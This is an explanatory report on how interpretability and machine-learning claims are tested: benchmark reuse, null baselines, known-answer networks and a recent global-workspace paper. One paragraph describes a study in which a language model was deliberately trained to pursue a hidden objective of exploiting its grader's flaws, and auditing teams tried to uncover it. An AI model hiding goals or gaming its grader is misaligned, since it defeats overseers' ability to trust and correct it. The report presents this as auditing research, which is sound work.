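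DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders within about 17 months of Anthropic's first results, which is quick compared with how long psychologists have kept citing findings that failed to replicate. A laboratory that wants a tool for its own models has a reason to abandon one that doesn't work, whereas an academic who cites a failed finding usually faces no consequences. One team's decision is weak evidence, though, and other researchers have kept working on the method.

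### When enthusiasm pays for itself

Much of this enthusiasm may be worthwhile, even though it leads to failed projects. Nobody could have tested sparse autoencoders on a large model without first paying to train them, and a funder who demanded proof beforehand would never have learned whether they worked. Suppose a new method has a one in ten chance of success and a first trial takes one researcher a year. Finding one method that works will then take ten years of research on average, including nine spent on methods that don't.

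Researchers can also be too sceptical. Text generation and reinforcement learning were once marginal areas of research. Someone who read only the 2018 randomisation test might have discarded Guided Backpropagation, and someone who read only the comparisons with probes might have overlooked that autoencoders can suggest new hypotheses. These mistakes are hard to count because nobody sees what an abandoned method might have achieved.

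Researchers waste work when they keep building on a claim that a quick test could have refuted. If fifty researchers each spend a year on one of the nine failed methods before anyone runs a one-week control, they lose fifty years of work that the control could have saved. To measure this waste in interpretability, someone would have to date the first serious control for each method and count the projects that began before and after it. Many projects begun before the control would suggest that researchers test methods too late, while many begun after a clear failure would suggest that they ignore the results, unless those later projects were testing a narrower use or trying to fix the method.

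Citation counts don't distinguish a project that depends on a claim from one that mentions it in passing. A better record would show which projects relied on the claim, what result would have made the researchers stop, and whether they stopped when they got it. Funders could ask researchers what result would make them stop when awarding a grant. Researchers could still pursue unlikely ideas, but it would be harder to redefine success after the money has been spent.

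## What benchmarks correct and what they miss

A researcher who has decided what result would make her abandon a method still needs a test that could produce it. In most areas of machine learning, she can use a shared benchmark instead of designing her own test.

### The common-task method

Under the common-task method, everyone in a field works on the same problem with the same data. The organisers release some examples for training and keep others hidden for testing. Each team submits a system, the organisers run it on the hidden examples, and a public table ranks the systems by a single score. ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show, is the best-known example. In its annual competition, a system could offer five labels for each photograph and got credit if one was right. The best system scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014.

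Furman argued that benchmarks let machine-learning researchers use weak statistics without much harm. They can try ideas quickly and report small gains with little checking, because people will drop an idea that fails to raise the score. His examples were ImageNet, MMLU (exam-style questions for language models) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Interpretability has no such score for how well researchers understand a network. In his view, researchers who bring the fast habits of mainstream machine learning into interpretability do so without the benchmarks that made those habits safe.

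The earlier formula for positive predictive value suggests why such a filter could work. A researcher who submits a system to a hidden test can't drop awkward examples or switch outcomes, which keeps the bias term u low. A test set with thousands of examples also keeps chance errors small. But the argument assumes that a higher score means a better system, and that the idea credited with the higher score produced it. Researchers have checked both assumptions, with different results.

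### Rebuilding ImageNet

A test set loses some of its value each time researchers use it to choose between systems. Suppose a team has 1,000 versions of a system, each of which would label 80% of all photographs correctly. Their scores on a test set of 10,000 photographs will differ by chance. If their errors are unrelated, the luckiest version will score about 81.3%, and the team may report that as progress. With only 100 photographs, the luckiest would score about 92%. Machine-learning researchers call this form of the winner's curse *overfitting* to the test set. By 2019 they had been tuning systems on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, so many of them expected the published scores to be badly inflated.

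Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by rebuilding the test set. They collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions as the original project, and selected 10,000 images. They then tested dozens of published systems on them.

Every system did worse. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that had made the approach famous in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. If overfitting were the cause, the newest systems should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. They lost slightly less. The new scores closely followed the line

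new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

so two systems that scored 70% and 80% on the old photographs would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones. The ten-point lead grew to eleven. The order hardly changed either. The original leader came third, the system in fourth place came first, and AlexNet was 64th both times. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection that researchers had probably tuned on even more heavily, the scores also fell and the leads grew by more.

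Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop to how the workers had chosen the photographs. Each worker picked out the images that showed a given object, and some images were easier to recognise than others. The team built three test sets from the same pool and removed any wrong labels they found.

| How the team chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked each one | Average change from the original score |
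|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked by the most workers | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs moved the average score by about 14 points, about as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet. A score such as "83% accurate" therefore depends heavily on which photographs are used. Whether one system scored better than another depended much less on that choice.

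### Why reuse did so little harm

The experiment couldn't distinguish between two plausible explanations. One is based on the Ladder, an algorithm for running competitions that reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. This keeps competitors from building on small, lucky gains. Researchers may have unintentionally followed a similar rule by paying attention only to systems that clearly beat the record.

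The other is that the systems were too alike. In the example above, the luckiest of 1,000 versions gained 1.3 points because their errors were unrelated. If the versions fail on mostly the same photographs, their scores rise and fall together, and choosing the best one gains very little. Recht and colleagues found that networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10.

Their test can't rule out every kind of overfitting. If reuse had inflated all the scores by about the same amount, the order and the gaps would look the same. To detect that, someone would have had to set aside a random part of the original photographs and keep it hidden for years, and the team knew of nobody who had. Still, the first assumption behind Furman's argument held up under a serious test. On these two benchmarks, years of competition with weak statistics produced systems that really were better.

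### Gains that vanished under equal tuning

Researchers in metric learning also had shared data and common scores. They train networks to place similar images close together, so that someone can submit a photograph of a bird and retrieve others of the same species. Papers from the late 2010s often reported that a new method had more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. (A *loss* is the quantity that training tries to reduce.)

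Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of these comparisons were unfair. One widely cited paper tested its method on a newer network than its rivals used, and that network scored about eight to ten points higher before any metric learning. Another paper's published code contained a setting, never mentioned in the paper, that added two points. Most papers had no separate data for tuning, so the researchers chose settings by their test scores. The old methods also looked worse than they were. A 2016 implementation used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs, and later papers copied its low numbers instead of running the old methods properly.

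Musgrave and colleagues then gave 14 methods the same network, the same image processing and the same 50 rounds of automatic tuning, and kept the test images out of the tuning. They trained each method ten times with its best settings. The table shows how often the closest match to a test image was of the same kind.

| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
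| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products sold online | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Some real progress remains for cars and products, but it is nowhere near a doubling.

One of the field's usual scores was also uninformative. It measures how well groups of nearby images match the true categories, and Musgrave and colleagues report it on a scale from 0 to 100. On the online products, networks with random weights scored between 73 and 81. Running this null baseline would have shown that a score of 80 meant almost nothing.

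The shared benchmark failed to expose these errors because it scored whole systems, while the papers made claims about one part, the loss. A system with a better network may retrieve more of the right birds, so its higher ranking can be correct even if the new loss contributed nothing. Several papers also offered theoretical explanations of why their loss worked so well. Musgrave and colleagues point out that if the gain came from elsewhere, those explanations must be wrong too. Furman's filter therefore works well for deciding which system to use, but much less well for judging claims about why it works, which are the kind interpretability researchers make.

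### When the test itself is faulty

The image systems that Recht and colleagues tested had all been trained on a fixed set of photographs, so the test answers couldn't have been in their training data. Language models are trained on vast amounts of internet text, which may include the test.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A system edits the code, and automated tests check whether the edit solves the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about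 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

Faulty tests and memorized solutions make each other worse. A good solution may fail a faulty test, but a copy of the original programmer's solution will pass it. Once the best systems have solved nearly all the sound problems, a system can raise its score further by reproducing memorized solutions. Faulty tests matter much less when systems score 20%, because plenty of sound problems remain to tell them apart. Benchmarks therefore most need auditing when they are nearly solved.

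### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Interpretability researchers can't check their explanations against a known answer, and neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and that engineers understand completely. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. The simulation was accurate enough to run video games, so Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal.

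They began by removing one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Each transistor performs only a small step in a general operation such as addition, but if only *Donkey Kong* needs that step to start, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that it is a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

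Next they looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the latest point on the screen. They found several with strong, tidy patterns like those of neurons in many published studies of vision. None of the five they examined in detail directly helped set brightness.

Other methods were partly right. One estimates whether one region of the chip influences another by checking whether activity in the first helps to predict later activity in the second. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, and some of these matched real signals, including the chip's internal clock. These results were true but explained little about how the chip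 computes. Jonas and Kording could tell which results were true only because they had the engineers' account of the chip, and neuroscientists have no comparable account of the brain to check their results against.

The methods have close counterparts in interpretability: removing a transistor is an ablation, and matching its activity to brightness resembles naming a neuron after the sentences that activate it most. One limit of the comparison is that the games only started up and nobody played them, so the chip used only a narrow range of its abilities. Jonas and Kording add that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation, because a failure could then have been traced to that calculation. Circuit researchers do something similar when they choose a narrow task such as the Mary-and-John sentences. Another limit is that a chip differs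 greatly from a brain or a trained network, though most of the differences should have made the researchers' job easier, since the chip is simpler and they had complete access to it.

### Networks built to have a known answer

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) did this for circuits by creating 86 small networks, similar in style to language models, with known circuits.

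A tool called Tracr could already translate a short program directly into a network, but most of the weights in the resulting network are zero, which makes it very unlike a network that has learned from data. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to follow the same programs. They first decided which component should carry out each step. During training, they ran the network on one input but gave a component the activity it would have had on another input. They made the matching change in the program and adjusted the network until both gave the same output. They also swapped the activity of components outside the circuit, which had no assigned step, and adjusted the network until those swaps had no effect. Without this extra training, those components still influenced the output.

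A circuit-finding method scores each connection's importance. Gupta and colleagues randomly paired connections in the circuit with connections outside it, and measured how often the method scored the one in the circuit higher. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method would get 1.

They compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time by ablation, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by training. In an earlier comparison, based partly on circuits people had found by hand, the two had performed about equally. A fast method that estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients did poorly, but a more careful version that uses integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

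The fast method may have done poorly only because of how the researchers built the networks. They trained the networks until they matched the program perfectly, which left the gradients very small, and both the fast method and subnetwork probing rely on gradients. So a method might fail on InterpBench and still work on an ordinary network. The known circuits aren't perfectly certain either, because some components outside them affected the output when the researchers replaced activity with zeros, a kind of ablation they hadn't used in training.

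### A shared score for ordinary networks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), came closer to the common-task method. It has public training data, a private test set and an online table of results. It uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The team included the last two because few interpretability researchers had studied them, so existing methods were less likely to have been tuned to them.

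Since nobody knows the true circuits in these models, the benchmark scores faithfulness. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to half of them, so nobody can gain by choosing a convenient size. Everyone also uses the same contrasting prompts for ablation. Mueller and colleagues then calculate two scores from the faithfulness f of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections:

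performance score = ∫ f(k) dk

distance score = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. Suppose faithfulness is 0.6 for every circuit with fewer than half the connections and 1.2 for every larger one. The performance score is 0.9, the average of the two. The distance score is 0.3, because the small circuits fall short of the network by 0.4 and the large ones overshoot it by 0.2. A high performance score shows that a method finds components that help with the task. A low distance score shows that its circuits behave like the whole network, including its mistakes, so it is the better measure of an explanation.

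Earlier researchers often used the word "faithfulness" for both goals, and the results show why this causes confusion. The best performance score for the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 Small is 2.43, which means that, on average, those circuits favor the right name almost two and a half times as strongly as the network they are supposed to explain.

Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect or learned which connections to keep. A second set of tests covered methods for locating a particular piece of information in a model, such as which answer is correct. Researchers choose a place in the network, change the information there and check whether the output changes as it should. A method that learns the place from labelled examples did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw activity,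 in line with the other comparisons from 2025. Mueller and colleagues regard the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress.

Teams then competed on the benchmark at a 2025 workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from three teams for finding circuits and from one team for locating information. Averaging the scores of several methods helped with finding circuits, as did discarding connections that helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others.

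The gains varied by model and task. On the Mary-and-John sentences, one new method had a distance score of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.75 for choosing connections at random. In Qwen 2.5, a slightly larger model, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.72 for random choice. Another entry was among the best on most tasks but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, much worse than the 0.13 of an existing method. Someone who tested only on GPT-2 Small, as much of the field has done, would have missed both weak results. The averaging team submitted results for only two of the four models. The private test for the multiple-choice task has only 50 questions, so small differences on that task may be luck.

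Four teams are also too few to provide the filter that Furman described. ImageNet exposed bad ideas quickly because many groups competed on it for years, and a benchmark with few entrants can't do that even if it is well designed.

### Tests of usefulness and of hidden objectives

Other benchmarks measure whether a method is useful rather than whether it finds the true mechanism. SAEBench (2025) scores sparse autoencoders on several practical tests, such as whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, alongside the usual measures of how well they rebuild a network's activity. It found that improvement on the usual measures didn't reliably bring improvement on the practical tests. AxBench (2025) tests whether a method can detect a given concept in a model's activity and make the model write about it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method that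 changed its internal activity, and sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks. These comparisons are fair tests of a tool, but they can't show whether an explanation is correct, since a method might steer a model well for reasons its developers have misunderstood.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The researchers knew the correct answer, and the model was much more realistic than the small networks in InterpBench. But the successful teams had searched the training data as well as the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability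 contributed. The researchers also knew only which objective they had trained into the model. How its weights produce that objective is as unclear as in any other network.

### Realistic networks or known answers

These tests involve a trade-off between realism and knowing what the network learned. Researchers don't know what a network learned if they train it in the ordinary way. If they force it to follow a particular program, they know the answer, but the forced training may make the network unusual. Furman raised this problem after one of InterpBench's developers, replying to his note, suggested that networks with known answers could serve interpretability as other benchmarks serve the rest of machine learning. He agreed that such tests were very valuable, but thought they had too many hidden problems for researchers to pursue higher scores and skip other checks.

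The published scores support him. Mueller and colleagues also included one small network with a known Mary-and-John circuit, built in the same way as those in InterpBench. Readers can therefore use the results table in Arad and colleagues to compare a method's score on a known circuit with its scores on ordinary models. One version of the fast gradient method estimates the effect of replacing activity with its average, and another estimates the effect of replacing it with activity from a contrasting prompt. The version with averages did slightly better on the known circuit, 0.78 against 0.73, but it had the worse distance score on all eleven combinations of ordinary model and task. The difference was large in GPT-2 Small, 0.29 against 0.03.

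The result comes from only one network, and the distance score uses contrasting prompts, which favours the version of the method that also uses them. Still, it is enough reason not to assume that the best method on a built network is also the best on an ordinary one.

Built networks are still worth using. In general, a method's failure on an easy case should lower confidence in it until someone explains the failure. Gupta and colleagues go further, arguing that a method that can't recover a circuit in a tiny network with one task won't give faithful results in a large one with thousands. That is too strong for methods that rely on gradients, given how small the gradients were. Testing a method on built networks also takes little computing. Each network took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor, and anyone can download the finished ones.

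When researchers study an ordinary network, they tend to stop looking once they find an explanation that seems sensible. With a network built for a benchmark, someone else has fixed the answer in advance, so a plausible explanation that doesn't match it is wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they recommend benchmarks with known answers as one remedy. They also warn that researchers who concentrate on toy networks may develop methods that work only on toy networks.

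Different ways of building a network leave different quirks. Tracr leaves most weights at zero, InterpBench's training leaves very small gradients, and a model trained to hide an objective has neither quirk but may have others. A method that succeeds on all three is less likely to depend on how a particular network was built. Researchers could also test directly whether methods rank the same on built networks as on ordinary ones by running every method on many networks of each kind, much as Recht and colleagues ran old systems on new photographs. The comparison above uses only one built network, and InterpBench has 85 more.

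## Standards of evidence for a new claim

When there is no benchmark with a known answer, readers have to judge the evidence for a new claim directly. A brain-imaging study of a dead fish showed how easily that judgment can go wrong.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A type of analysis common at the time then found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed related to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each cube separately. With 8,000 cubes and a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight would pass by chance even in a brain with no activity.

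The analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by that number. To keep the chance of even one false positive across 8,000 cubes below 5%, each cube's p-value would have to be below 0.05/8,000, or about 0.000006.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. An interpretability method produces a "dead salmon" when it finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In the paper's example, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and compared its internal activity with whether each review was positive or negative. Without a correction, several correlations were significant. A probe trained on the same activity also did better than guessing.

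Correcting for the number of tests would probably eliminate the correlations, but the probe would probably still succeed because its success reflects the words in the reviews. The autoencoder features found in random networks are a similar case.

The paper therefore compares the trained network with many random ones. If B is the number of random networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

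If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers ran this test with 100 random networks for each of three tasks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed the test.

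The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, which earlier researchers had used as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the representations of the names explained about 45% of the variation in location before any later layer had processed them. When the researchers kept these representations and randomised the layers above, the figure was still about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did better than the randomised ones, clearly so by the last layer, so the claim held, but they added much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

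### Treating an explanation as an estimate

A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters reports an estimate with a margin of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation of a network in the same way. The explanation is a simplified model of the network, and researchers should state which questions it is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure its errors. The error of an explanation e is then an average over those questions:

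error(e) = average of D(network's answer, e's answer)

D is the size of the disagreement on one question. For a circuit, a question might be which name the network would favour in a particular sentence if a certain attention head were switched off. Researchers can ask only a sample of the questions, so the measured error is uncertain. If several explanations do equally well within that uncertainty, researchers should report all of them.

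A study might contain several kinds of mistake. Its estimate may be noisy because it used few prompts. Every explanation of the kind the researcher considered may fit the data badly, or several incompatible ones may fit well. The measurement may also not match the claim, as when a probe detects information in a network and the researcher concludes that the network uses it. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the noise but doesn't fix the other problems.

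A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper allows this as long as the researcher reports the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

### What each safeguard catches

No single check covers all these mistakes.

| Safeguard | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | A result that the method also gives when there is nothing to find | A wrong explanation of a real difference from the baseline |
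| Correction for many tests | Chance findings in a large search | A real pattern with the wrong interpretation |
| Causal intervention | Information that the network contains but doesn't use | Other pathways that do the same job |
| Prediction on unseen cases | An explanation that fits only the examples behind it | A rival explanation that predicts the same results |
| Comparison with simple methods | A complicated method that adds nothing | A mistake that both methods share |
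| Pre-registration | Choices made after seeing the results | A bad plan, faithfully followed |
| A second model | An accident of one network | A fault in the method that recurs in every network |

Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many tests were run. A researcher who browses thousands of features and picks out a striking one may never have run a formal test, so she has no number to correct for. She can instead select features using one set of texts and report how they score on another.

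Causal interventions can mislead when a network has redundant components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher removes either component, the network still works, so the remaining one looks like the whole explanation. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help her choose between A and B, because each has one component. But she can rule out A alone by forcing it to 0 without intervening on B. An explanation that contains only A predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1 when its input is 1. Only the explanation with both components predicts the output correctly whichever component she forces. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish the candidate explanations.

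A prediction is most informative when rival explanations disagree about it. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron in a system that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a masculine or feminine article. In the training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine form might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Testing more sentences like those in the training text can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same response. The researcher needs a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

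Preregistration helps only if researchers follow the plan or disclose their departures from it, and most of the preregistered psychology articles that Brodeur and colleagues examined had departed from their plans. Null baselines are easier to enforce because other people can run them later. They also take little compute in this field, since shuffling the labels or randomising one block of layers doesn't require retraining the network.

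### Grading whole families of methods

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and under changed conditions, which includes what this report calls replication and robustness. It is predictive if it describes how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested yet.

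Concept bottleneck models, one of the four families, are networks that first identify concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of disease in a knee X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
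| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The team assigned the grades by its own judgement, without a stated scoring rule, and some are debatable. Attention weights fail on falsifiability, yet Jain and Wallace derived two testable predictions from the claim that attention explains a model's answers, and both predictions held up poorly. Probes pass on reproducibility, but a probe can give the same impressive result every time even on a random network. Grading individual claims would be more useful, because a claim such as "this head attends to the previous word" is easy to disprove if it is false, whatever one thinks of attention weights in general.

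In his 2023 essay series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper argued for a more practical standard, which is to judge tools by whether they help engineers solve real problems, such as finding a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden in a network. A plausible but wrong explanation won't help engineers find the flaw, and whoever hid it can check their answer. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test of usefulness also needs a null baseline. If engineers find the flaw just as often with explanations taken from a random network, their success is not evidence that the tool works.

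### Whether stricter practice works

If these safeguards work, findings from researchers who adopt them should replicate more often. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) reported this result. Four laboratories tested 16 new findings using large samples, pre-registration and openly shared methods, then repeated one another's studies. About 86% of the replications were statistically significant, compared with around half in earlier projects.

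*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the paper's main claim, although they reported that they had. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Preregistration is supposed to prevent both problems.

The retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings are false. But the study would have been weak evidence for the reforms even without these faults, because it had no comparison group of laboratories that worked in the usual way. The four laboratories may have chosen effects that were unusually easy to replicate.

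The remaining evidence is mostly about selective reporting. Registered reports in psychology support their first hypothesis much less often than ordinary articles do, and large heart trials reported a benefit far less often once researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Neither comparison was randomised, and neither measured whether the remaining positive results were more likely to replicate. Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax compared replication projects over time and found no overall improvement. The strongest case for a safeguard comes from human genetics, where a much stricter significance threshold was part of the field's recovery.

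There is fairly good evidence that stricter rules reduce the number of positive results, but little evidence that they raise the share that replicate. Individual safeguards in interpretability have better support. Comparisons with random networks, random directions and ordinary probes have each exposed a specific mistake that can be confirmed without a field-wide trial.

### Exploration and confirmation

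Some researchers think that strict standards would harm a field this young. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 note, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic's interpretability team defended looking closely at examples. A summary number can measure the wrong thing, especially before researchers know what there is to measure. Someone who looks directly at a network's features may see structure so rich that it could hardly be an artefact of the method.

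Their criterion is reasonable, but people are bad at judging by eye whether it is met. BERT's supposed song-title neuron seemed to have this kind of structure, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions seemed to have it too.

Berna Devezer and three colleagues argued in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) that reformers had promoted new rules without proving that the rules do what people claim. For example, researchers can sometimes use the same data both to choose a hypothesis and to test it, although reformers often say they can't. A baker who tries five tricks and tests the one that worked best can get a valid result if the test allows for her having picked the best of five. Pre-registration doesn't guarantee a valid result either, since a researcher can register a bad analysis and carry it out exactly.

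This is a good argument against requiring any one safeguard in all research. It does little to justify picking the best of five tricks and reporting an ordinary test, because a valid correction requires the information the researcher left out.

A common compromise is to separate exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests them, and to label each clearly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and exempts exploratory work from its framework. Readers could then take an interest in a striking feature without treating it as established.

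The compromise is sensible, but it depends on researchers respecting the label. They may call their examples preliminary in the discussion but state the conclusion as fact in the title, and others will cite the claim in the title. Many studies also contain both kinds of work, so labeling each claim makes more sense than labeling each paper. Some controls, such as running a method on a random network, take so little effort that even exploratory work should include them.

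### A recent claim: a global workspace in language models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which makes a claim ambitious enough to need all of these safeguards. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once, such as speech and planning. The team claims that language models have developed something with a similar function. They report that a small part of a model's internal activity holds the concepts the model can report, keep in mind on request and reason with, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

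The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's later output, on average, across 1,000 prompts. This gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. Strong activity along the "spider" direction suggests that the model is ready to produce the word "spider", even if it never does. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can reproduce.

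For example, researchers gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The paper's best evidence is causal. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken concept produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also tested whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activity. They built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation but changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials.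 The outside part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity fixed.

*Predictions that could have failed.* The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, some connection with verbal report is built in. Other results don't follow from the definition, so they could have come out differently. The researchers showed a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The pattern was similar across eight passages, as expected if routine writing doesn't depend on the workspace.

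Outside experts supplied another prediction in replies that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, noted in their first draft that the paper had not shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. They suggested presenting a stimulus at different strengths. The final paper includes a related test, in which the researchers blended the representations of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activity changed gradually with the blend, but from about the layer where the proposed workspace begins, it switched sharply from one country to the other, as measured without the lens. Because this test blended two words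 rather than varying the strength of one stimulus, it differs from the one they suggested, and Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated.

As null baselines for its ablations, the team removed random directions and applied random disturbances of the same size. When the team asked a model to think of a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept often appeared in the lens, but it almost never did without the instruction. These controls all use trained models. An untrained network can't answer the questions, so it would be of little use for checking the swaps, but it would be a good check on the claim that the workspace occupies a distinct band of layers.

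The logit lens is an older, simpler technique that converts a middle layer's activity directly into words, as if it were the last layer's. Gurnee and colleagues say that it already captures much of the same structure as their new lens, though less reliably in early layers. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the invited responses, found their comparisons persuasive. He also observed that versions of the new lens restricted to the next word were only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from considering later words too. According to the newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the critic Erik Hoel treats the similarity as a reason to doubt that the new method deserves a name of its own. That is a fair point about novelty, but the similar results also lend some support to the underlying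 finding, although the two methods are closely related and could share a fault.

*Flexible choices.* The researchers had to decide how many directions count as the J-space, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They used 10 in the ablations, 16 in a test of verbal report and 25 in the test of reasoning. Results also depend on the strength of a swap. In one experiment, they replaced a concept such as "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for animals, months and numbers. Of 192 swaps, 76 gave the predicted answer at normal strength and 101 at double strength. The team reports both figures, so readers can see how much the choice matters. According to the same newsletter, Hoel also objects that they drew the boundaries between groups of layers after seeing the results. Fixing the boundaries and other settings on one model and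 then applying them unchanged to another would answer that objection.

Hoel's main criticism, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, is that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. The objection is strong against using the lens to decide whether a model is conscious, since no experiment in the paper could show that the lens had got the answer wrong. It doesn't apply to the claim about spiders and ants, which would have failed if the swaps had left the answers unchanged.

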